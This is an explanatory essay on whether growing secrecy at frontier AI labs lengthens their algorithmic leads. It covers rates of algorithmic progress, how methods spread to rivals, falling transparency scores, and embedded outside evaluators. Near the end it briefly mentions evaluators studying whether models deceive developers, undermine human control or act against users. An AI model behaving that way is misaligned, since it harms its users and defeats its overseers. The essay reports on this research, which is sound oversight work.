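# Does rising secrecy at frontier AI labs lengthen their algorithmic leads?

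## What is an algorithmic lead, and how could secrecy lengthen it?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. In the 2010s such companies usually explained new methods in research papers, often in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the work. Since about 2020 they have withheld more and more about their models' architecture, data and training. They do this partly for competitive reasons, since a rival who cannot read how a method works should, on the face of it, take longer to copy it.

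Labs act as if secrecy lengthens their leads. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their makers, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) without most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic had redacted that evidence as information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

An algorithmic lead is how long one developer has useful methods that a given rival lacks. Other kinds of lead look much the same from outside. A lab may be ahead because it owns more chips, or may only seem ahead because it releases its models promptly while a rival keeps a better one for its own work (internal deployment). Outsiders can usually measure only the capability lag, the time between the first model to reach some test score and a follower's first model to reach it. This lag depends on methods, chips and release dates, so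 a lab with worse methods but twice the chips may show no lag at all.

### What goes into a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first and largest training run, a computer adjusts them until the model predicts general text well. Post-training then makes the model useful, for example as an assistant that follows instructions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists computation ("compute"), data and algorithms as the three inputs to this process.

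They study the third input, algorithmic insights, which they define as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system by making it more capable or cheaper to train and run. They exclude chips, raw datasets, finished weights and anything already public. A new way of cleaning or selecting text counts as an insight, although the text itself does not, so the boundary with data is not entirely clear.

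RAND sorts insights by the stage at which developers use them. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, belongs to pretraining. Older designs read text one word at a time, while a transformer relates the words to each other in parallel, which suits modern chips. The standard example in post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Speculative decoding belongs to inference, the stage when a finished model is run. A small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which produces text faster.

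A thief who takes a model's weights has one working model and can use it the same day. Someone who learns an insight has no model to run yet, but can apply the insight to every model they train afterwards, provided they have the computing power, data and engineers. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable than any single model.

How long an insight stays exclusive depends a good deal on its size, access, medium and observability. A trick that fits in a few lines is easier to remember and repeat than a training system of tens of thousands of lines. Access is the number of staff who need the insight to do their jobs, and the medium may be code, a design document, a slide or only somebody's memory. Observability is the degree to which outsiders can infer the insight from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, but the idea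 of a reasoning model, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before it answers, was plain to anyone who used one.

An insight's value to whoever gets it also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it gives an advantage before something better replaces it or another group finds it independently. RAND gives a range of weeks to years. Valuable insights are not necessarily easy to protect. The transformer's attention mechanism is among the most valuable in the field, yet it is compact enough to be leaked in an overheard phone call.

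### What a lead is worth in computation

A six-month lead matters more when methods are improving quickly, so researchers convert time into effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used. A lab that learns to reach the same result with half the computation has doubled its effective compute with the same hardware.

Converting a lead in months into a difference in computation requires knowing how fast methods improve. If they improve by a factor of g each year, a rival m months behind on all of them needs g^(m/12) times the leader's computation to train an equally good model. At a threefold yearly improvement, a rival needs 1.7 times the leader's computation if it is six months behind and 2.3 times if it is nine months behind.

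The threefold figure goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, noting each model's number of parameters N, the amount of training text D, and its loss L, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Their starting point was a known scaling law,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

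where the other letters are constants. They then let N and D grow "in effect" by a fixed percentage each year, so that a newer model behaves like a larger, better-fed model of an earlier date. The percentages that best fit the record give the rate of progress. On their preferred version, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Halving every eight months comes to a factor of 2.8 a year, which others have rounded to three.

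That estimate is very uncertain. In the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, Ho and colleagues kept the eight-month figure but gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. A nine-month lag would multiply the compute needed by only 1.3 at the slow end of that range and by about 23 at the fast end. The method also covers only pretraining and cannot separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. Ho and colleagues say it gives no reliable figures for short periods, which is a problem here because leads between labs are months long.

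Later work has changed the explanation for these gains more than the headline estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes 88% of the gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023 (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes: the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the "Chinchilla" correction, which showed that labs should train smaller models on more text for a given amount of computation. Both changes help more in larger training runs. Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from applying the same two ideas in training runs whose computation grows about fourfold a year.

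Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. If methods behave like this, a secret method gives a frontier lab a large advantage over another frontier lab, but a rival with a small budget loses little by not knowing it. The formula is also unreliable over short periods because progress comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer is about seven times as efficient as earlier designs, so a developer without it would have needed about seven times as much compute whether the delay lasted three months or twelve. In a period with few advances, a developer nine months behind could be at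 almost no disadvantage.

Several writers have tried to isolate the contribution of methods alone. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, while newer model recipes improved it only 3.7-fold, or about 1.24 times a year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similar estimate by argument: apart from the transformer and its proper tuning, improvements to the core learning method have probably come to less than tenfold since 2018, or some 30% a year. Byrnes disclaims any expertise in training models, but the reasoning is useful, particularly on why insiders give higher numbers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 at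 about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects some double counting. For example, a lab might buy more chips, find that they sit idle more often because of the extra connections between them, and have its engineers restore the old efficiency. The engineers may record a gain of 1.5 times, but an outside observer would see only more chips running as efficiently as before.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, 3.5-fold a year. It starts with growth in the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. It then subtracts the growth that extra computation alone would explain and attributes the rest to better methods, including post-training. However, its estimate of the effect of computation alone is based on just two model families.

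| Estimate | Covers | Yearly factor | Cost of a six-month lag | Cost of a nine-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Pretraining and post-training | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, rounded | Pretraining, methods and data quality | 3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Byrnes | Core learning methods since 2018 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Patel and Han | Public model recipes, small scale | 1.24 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

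Three is a defensible round number for everything a follower might lack, including know-how about data. It looks too high for learning methods in the narrow sense, at least up to 2025. But these studies rely on public recipes and published model sizes, which would tend to understate progress inside the labs if the labs were hiding their best methods.

The rate of algorithmic progress may also have changed. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer view of where the company stands. Using this record, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that a logarithmic measure of loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Loss also falls when a lab uses more computation,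 so this is not a sevenfold jump in algorithmic progress. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once. Outsiders have little evidence to settle the question. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, and remarked that labs rarely share such data.

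*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the training computation. On that scaling, a rival with the same chips but methods 2.3 times less efficient would make about 14% more errors. That difference may decide which of two similar products a customer buys, but it would not put the leader's model in a different class. The main threat to a follower is a secret method that gives the leader's model an ability that extra computation would not have provided.

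### How a secret reaches a rival

Fogelson and colleagues treat progress in algorithms as something all developers share at once, but labs use secrecy to try to prevent that sharing. If a lab stops publishing, its methods can still reach rivals through leaks, theft, or employees who change jobs. Rivals can also study the product. This is easier with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, than with a closed model, which the company offers only through its own service. But even with a closed model, a rival can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Finally, a rival can independently rediscover a method without any information from the lab that found it first.

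A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how these channels combine. Suppose each channel delivers a given secret to a given rival at a constant yearly rate, independently of the others. A channel with a rate of 0.5, acting alone, would take two years on average to deliver the secret.

| Channel | Deliveries per year | Average wait if it were the only channel |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 2 | 6 months |
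| Study of the product | 0.75 | 16 months |
| Job moves | 0.5 | 24 months |
| Independent rediscovery | 0.5 | 24 months |
| Leaks and theft | 0.25 | 48 months |

Independent rates add up. If their sum is R per year, the chance that the secret has not arrived after t years is e^(−Rt), and the average wait is 1/R years. Here R is 4, so the average wait is three months. Without publication, R falls to 2 and the average wait doubles to six months.

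After learning a method, a rival still needs time to get it working in a training run. If that takes three months, the lead rises from six months to nine. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the same delay applies to all the leader's methods, the rival's handicap grows from a factor of 1.7 to 2.3. Publication was the fastest channel in the table, as fast as all the others combined, but closing it completely added three months to the lead.

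How much an end to publication lengthens the average wait depends almost entirely on the speed of the other channels. If they were twice as fast, the wait would grow only from two months to three. If they were a quarter as fast, it would grow from about five months to two years. Once publication has stopped, a lab that also prevented every leak and theft would gain less than a month, because those were never the main route. Keeping the product away from rivals entirely would add more than three and a half months, but the lab would then have no product to sell.

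How long secrets last varies widely around the average. In the example, about one secret in seven is still safe after a year without publication, compared with one in fifty with publication. RAND's properties help explain which ones survive. If an insight is highly observable, rivals can learn it sooner by studying the product. If it is small and many people have access to it, job moves and leaks are more likely to spread it. An idea that several groups are already close to will tend to be rediscovered quickly. A large training system that outsiders can't see and few people understand as a whole might spread slowly by all of these routes.

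In practice, the channels are not independent. A new product shows rivals that something is possible, which prompts some of them to look for it, and a single departing employee may carry twenty secrets. The three months of implementation can also vary. A paper with code gives a rival far more to work with than a remark overheard at a party, and much of what makes a method work is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and documents do not fully record. An end to publication could therefore slow the second stage as well as the first, in which case the example would understate the effect of secrecy. However, a lab has many rivals, and its lead over the first of them to get the method is shorter than its lead over a typical one.

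### When every lab keeps secrets

In practice, the other labs hide their methods too, rather than just waiting as assumed so far. Take two equal labs, each of whose own discoveries multiply its efficiency by 1.5 each year. If they share everything at once, each lab's efficiency grows by 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 times a year. Suppose instead that each hides its discoveries for half a year. Each then has all its own methods but lacks the other's from the last six months, which are worth 1.5^(1/2), or about 1.2 times. Neither leads, but both are about 1.2 times less efficient than they would be if they shared everything. At the shared pace of 2.25 times a year, that sets each of them back three months.

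An outsider that discovers nothing itself and learns everything half a year late is worse off, 1.2 times behind either lab. So mutual secrecy can put a leading group further ahead of the rest without putting any member ahead of the others. If the two labs are unequal, the more inventive one gains, because it withholds more than it misses. The loss to the field stays at 1.2 times only if the labs work on different things. If they spend staff time rediscovering what the other already knows, progress itself slows.

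Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out much of this reasoning before the labs became more secretive. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) asks whether the world would be better off if developers freely released their source code and published their algorithms. He grants that secrecy wastes effort because developers duplicate each other's work. He also points out that originators keep some advantage even under full openness, because copying and implementing an idea takes time (the three months in the example above).

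Bostrom's main claim is that the race is closer when every developer has the same algorithms, because developers then differ mainly in computation and data. He worried that a leader with rivals close behind could not stop without risking its lead. If making a powerful system safe took six months of extra work after the system was ready, a developer with a lead of less than six months would have to give up first place to do it.

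The two-lab example complicates that argument but does not refute it. Closed development does spread developers out, but it does not necessarily open a gap between the first and the second, which is the gap that would allow a pause. Bostrom's own remarks on group size support this. Under complete secrecy, a group must make every discovery itself, so its chance of winning grows faster than its size. When ideas are public and victory needs one last insight, the chance grows roughly in proportion to size. On this view, secrecy favours large groups over small ones but gives one large group much less of an advantage over another.

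"Complete secrecy" is also a limiting case, in which every rate in the table except rediscovery is zero. Bostrom knew that secrecy is incomplete in practice. He named the movement of staff and interns as an important way for ideas to spread, and allowed that whatever developers published in 2017 might well have become common knowledge by the time it mattered, even without publication. A lab's secret methods are always becoming known to others, so its lead lasts only while new discoveries replace the methods that are no longer secret.

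Keeping that stock hidden also makes it harder to attract researchers, who like to publish because it builds their reputation with peers and future employers. Bostrom thought this motive was strongest among the most capable young researchers, whom the labs most wanted to hire. At the time of the paper, this pushed labs towards openness. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and the recently founded OpenAI had made openness part of its brand.

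## What have labs stopped publishing, and when?

The openness that Bostrom observed in 2017 faded over several years. OpenAI first held back model weights. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four sizes. OpenAI argued in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that people might use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released a second size in May and eventually the two largest, having found "minimal evidence of misuse so far". The full release took nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

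OpenAI also left the training data out of GPT-2's first release (*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, 2021). But the GPT-2 paper described its design and how OpenAI had collected the text, so other groups could try to reproduce the model. OpenAI's stated reason for delaying the full release was concern about misuse, not competition.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), still looks like a research paper of the 2010s. One table lists the training text by source. Common Crawl, a scrape of the public web, came to 410 billion tokens after filtering (a token is a word or part of a word) and made up 60% of the text used in training. WebText2, a smaller collection, had 19 billion tokens but made up 22%. The researchers trained the model on 300 billion tokens and sampled more often from the sources they considered better,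 so training went through WebText2 about three times but covered less than half of Common Crawl. They had found that raw web text was worse than curated collections, and they explained in an appendix how they cleaned it.

The table was directly useful to rivals because it showed which text OpenAI had chosen to repeat and how often, choices that can take expensive experiments to make. The paper also described the network's layers, the training settings and the computation used. But OpenAI identified two collections of books only as "Books1" and "Books2", and it did not release GPT-3's weights, instead selling access to the model through its own service.

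The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in March 2023, describes the model's capabilities and risks at length but covers how OpenAI built it in only a few lines.

| Item | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer, with the number and width of layers | "Transformer-style", no details |
| Size | 175 billion parameters | Withheld |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
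| Training computation | About 3 × 10^23 operations | Withheld |
| Data | Five sources, with amounts, proportions and filtering | Public and licensed data, no details |
| Training method | Prediction of the next token, with settings | Prediction of the next token, then reinforcement learning from human feedback, no settings |
| Weights | Withheld | Withheld |

OpenAI gave two reasons for the omissions: "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It did not say which reason applied to which item. The safety worry with GPT-2 was that people would misuse the model itself, but someone who wants to misuse GPT-4 through OpenAI's service gains little from knowing how many parameters it has. Both reasons therefore depend largely on the assumption that withholding such details makes it harder for others to build a similar model.

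### Methods, weights and hidden models

OpenAI withheld the weights of both GPT-3 and GPT-4, but it published the method for GPT-3 and not for GPT-4. Meta let people download the weights of Llama 4 but published no technical report on it, as *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2025) notes. Anyone could run Llama 4 and examine its structure, but the weights don't show how Meta chose the training text or which experiments failed.

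A lab can also train a model for internal use and keep its existence secret. Rivals then have no product to study and no sign that a new ability is possible.

Keeping methods secret protects an algorithmic lead most directly. Keeping weights secret mainly stops others from using a finished model without paying to train it, although it also hides the architecture. Keeping a model itself secret hides how far ahead the lab is, which makes its rivals' capability lag look shorter than it is.

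### Google's rules and OpenAI's hidden reasoning

Google published the transformer and much of the other work that language models depend on. In February 2023, Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research, told staff that Google would now share papers only after turning the work into products, the Washington Post reported that May. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, built on Google's transformer design, less than three months before Dean told staff.

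In April 2025, the Financial Times reported stricter publication rules at Google DeepMind, citing interviews with seven current and former researchers. Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months before publication, and their authors needed approval from several staff members. DeepMind replied that it was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish and contribute to the wider research community. This reply does not contradict the researchers' account, though the experience of seven people may not be typical of such a large organisation.

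A six-month embargo is milder than the omissions in the GPT-4 report. If the paper is then published, rivals get the method after six months at the latest. The approval requirement could matter more if it stops papers altogether, but there is no public count of papers that DeepMind's researchers wrote and never released.

OpenAI later began withholding part of its models' output. When it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. In its announcement, OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw text for signs of trouble. Rivals could have used the raw text as worked examples to train their own models.

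OpenAI still restricted access to its models' raw chains of thought two years later. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, had to negotiate "privileged access" to them, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

### How far has disclosure fallen?

Documents from a few companies can't show how widespread the change is. The best-known attempt to measure it is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. They award a company up to 100 points, one for each item of information it discloses about its main model. The items range from training data and computation to customers and policies on misuse. Companies can contest their scores before publication.

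*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025 (40.69 before truncation). The three editions differ in ways that affect these averages.

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Indicators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | Original 100 | 37 |
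| May 2024 | 14 | Companies' own reports to the Index | Original 100 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies' reports, the researchers' own search for six | Revised 100 | 40 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new procedure, in which the researchers asked companies to fill in a report. On average, each company disclosed new information on about 17 of the 100 items, and several revealed for the first time how much computation they had used. This suggests that companies had left some of the information unpublished because reporting it took effort, rather than because they had a policy of withholding it.

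The fall in 2025 also has several causes. Wan and colleagues added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, whose scores ranged from 14 to 32. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop. Five of the companies scored in 2024 were not scored in 2025. The researchers also changed the indicators for the first time and made several harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own website. Of the companies contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

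Of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions of the Index, seven scored lower in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google six and Anthropic five. Because the rules were harder in 2025, a five-point loss may not mean that Anthropic disclosed any less. Larger losses such as Meta's are harder to explain that way, and Meta had stopped publishing a technical report for its flagship model. Google published its Gemini 2.5 report well after releasing the model. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company and one of the Index's top scorers, disclosed its training computation in 2024 (6 × 10^23 operations) but not in 2025.

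The total score is also a poor measure of secrecy about methods, because most of the indicators concern other things. In the 2025 edition, three indicators cover training methods, three cover data processing and four cover the model itself. A company can lose as many points for withholding information about water use, whistleblowers or the location of its users as for withholding information about its architecture.

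The four indicators on the model itself are more relevant. They cover basic properties such as size and architecture, a detailed description of the architecture, any other model it was derived from, and the computation needed to run it. Stanford CRFM reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on all four. Anthropic is not on that list, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) names it with OpenAI and Google as companies that have not disclosed parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most computation-heavy models.

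The AI Index, a separate yearly survey, counts models rather than scoring companies. It uses the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models, which includes many from outside the frontier labs. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, and made the code fully open source for only four. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. Releasing training code is a demanding test of openness, since a good paper can explain a method without it, but the trend fits the rest of the evidence.

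In the same survey, the largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, even though training computation has kept growing. Stanford HAI attributes the plateau at least partly to frontier labs no longer reporting parameter counts. Epoch AI can often estimate a model's training computation from its hardware or test scores, but these estimates are less certain than published figures.

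Ho and colleagues based their estimate of algorithmic progress on parameter counts and dataset sizes. Withholding these figures therefore also makes it harder to measure that progress and to determine how secrecy affects it.

### Developers who still publish

Some developers still explain their methods in detail, and several of the most important of these are Chinese. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with a technical report that gave the architecture, the parameter count (671 billion), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the chip-hours used. OpenAI had disclosed none of these for GPT-4.

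DeepSeek nevertheless scored only 32 in the Transparency Index, and Alibaba, another major Chinese publisher of open-weight models, scored 26. The scores are low partly because many indicators have nothing to do with methods, so a rival engineer would learn far more from DeepSeek's report than its score suggests. But both companies also disclose little about their data. Wan and colleagues divide the developers of open models into two groups, with IBM and AI21 Labs averaging 81 points and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaging 30.

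Most open releases lack full information about their training data. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). None included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. Such a recipe would let a skilled engineer assemble a roughly equivalent training set. Fully open releases come mainly from outside the large companies. For example, a Swiss public consortium trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

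The missing recipes may be the most valuable part, as Patel and Han's experiments suggested. Results from OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, suggest the same. Stanford HAI reports that the model matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful pruning, deduplication and selection of its training text. Matching on a few tests does not make the two models equal. The institute publishes its data and code, so rivals can study the whole recipe.

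In 2026, a lab behind the frontier can therefore learn about good architectures and training methods from published work, without help from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Secrecy at those three labs protects only what goes beyond that work, plus data know-how, which hardly anyone shares.

### What may outside evaluators publish?

OpenAI said in the GPT-4 report that it planned to give further technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness. By late 2026 the leading labs had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, and the dispute had shifted to what those evaluators could make public.

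In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its safety decisions, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Evaluators therefore see this material on the public's behalf and publish their conclusions. For its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February 2026 risk report.

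The labs' public promises went further than their first negotiating positions. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. In October, however, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

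According to the Reuters story summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's discussions with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, although it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports and usually just removed secret details.

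A trade secret can also be evidence about safety, another person with knowledge of such dealings told Reuters. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is an example. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI. The team will study, among other things, whether OpenAI's training gives models an incentive to undermine human control. It would be hard to present full evidence on that without describing the training.

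On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may still explain how these limits affected its conclusions.

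Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo was also saying OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. The narrower pilot might leave Apollo unable to judge whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

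These precautions are good evidence that the labs fear losing secrets through people who have worked inside them, but they are no evidence that any evaluator has passed a secret to a rival.

Transluce also agreed to publish results only on released models, although its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction affects the measurement of leads because the public knows that such a model exists but will not learn from Transluce how capable it is. The pretraining record that OpenAI released in the same month is more informative about the company's progress, though not about the methods behind it.

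## Were withheld methods copied more slowly than published ones?

OpenAI published GPT-3's method and withheld GPT-4's. If withholding a method slows imitation, rivals should have needed longer to match GPT-4 than GPT-3. The table adds five results to this comparison. A rival counts as matching a result if it scored about as well on the tests in use at the time, whether or not it used the same method.

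| Result | What the developer disclosed | In hand | Announced | First rival to match it | First match with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Method | About January 2020 | May 2020 | Gopher, December 2020 (7 months) | OPT-175B, May 2022 (2 years) |
| AlphaFold 2 | Outline, then full paper in July 2021 | Unknown | November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 (7 months, near match) | The same |
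| GPT-4 | Test results | August 2022 | March 2023 | Gemini Ultra and Claude 3 Opus, February and March 2024 (11 to 12 months) | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 (16 months) |
| AlphaFold 3 | Results, then method without code in May 2024 | By October 2023 | October 2023 | Chai-1, September 2024 (10 months, or 4 from the paper) | The same |
| o1 | Outline | November 2023, by press reports | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (4 months) | The same |
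| Claude Opus 4.5 | Test results | Unknown | November 2025 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 (under a month) | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 (5 months) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Test results | Unknown | September 2026 | Not established | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 (2 months) |

The "in hand" dates are the least certain, because labs rarely say when they finished a model.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4

The fullest history of GPT-3's imitators is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote in 2022 after consulting about 30 specialists. Cottier found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. DeepMind did not announce Gopher for another year, and Cottier took the earlier date from an appendix to the Gopher paper. The announcement dates alone would put DeepMind's lag at 19 months instead of seven.

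Other models of GPT-3's scale began to appear publicly in May 2021. AI21 Labs, for example, began selling access to one that August. The first successful deliberate replica of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, described in *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022). Meta released it two years after GPT-3, along with its code and a logbook of what went wrong during training. It scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. The volunteer collective EleutherAI also worked from the GPT-3 paper and reused its training settings, but its largest model had only 20 billion parameters, against GPT-3's 175 billion.

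Cottier blames these delays mainly on the cost of computation, and secondarily on a shortage of engineers who had trained large models. Cottier estimates that OpenAI's final training run cost about $12 million and that Meta's cost about $1.7 million two years later, partly because Meta had newer chips. Energy use fell as well. *BLOOM* (2022), the report on another open model of the same size, gives 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3, 324 for OPT and 433 for BLOOM.

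Missing information mattered less. Cottier estimates that OpenAI's published settings saved EleutherAI about a month. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by two months but Meta by only two weeks, and the lack of a public dataset delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks. These are one researcher's judgements, with wide ranges, but few others have tried to estimate the delay from each kind of missing detail. The estimates suggest that secrecy holds back a small group more than a large company.

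DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips. Cottier thinks they didn't know a model like GPT-3 was worth building until OpenAI showed what GPT-3 could do. This is probably truer of Google than of DeepMind, which had begun to scale up its language models before GPT-3 appeared.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. The first public rivals of similar ability, Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, followed 11 and 12 months after that release. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which it described as comparable to GPT-4 on many tasks. In December 2024 DeepSeek's V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score from four tests (94.1 against 95.5).

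Counting only public releases, other labs took 12 to 15 months to follow GPT-3 and 11 or 12 months to follow GPT-4. The wait for downloadable weights fell from two years after GPT-3 to 16 months after GPT-4. The two-year figure counts OPT-175B, whose weights Meta gave only to researchers it approved, so the drop is larger if anyone must be able to download the weights. In November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, Cottier was 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was freely available for download.

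So rivals matched the secret model at least as quickly as the published one. But ChatGPT came out between the two releases, and companies were spending far more on language models in 2023 than in 2020.

### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, won the field's main competition, CASP14, in November 2020. Its first imitators did their work before DeepMind had published the method, though people often cite AlphaFold 2 as an example of open science.

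Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes what a small academic team knew about DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 when it built its own protein-structure predictor, RoseTTAFold. DeepMind had disclosed that AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's structure from its sequence with a single trainable network, used attention to compare related proteins, and had a component that handled rotations in space correctly. It had not yet disclosed the exact architecture, loss functions or training techniques. RoseTTAFold appeared on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's paper.

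RoseTTAFold came close to matching AlphaFold 2. On a measure of how well predicted protein shapes fit the real ones, it averaged 80.3%, by Epoch AI's reading of a chart, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold also used about half the computation. The gap may be due partly to the details DeepMind had withheld and partly to the smaller training run, but the published figures do not show how much each contributed.

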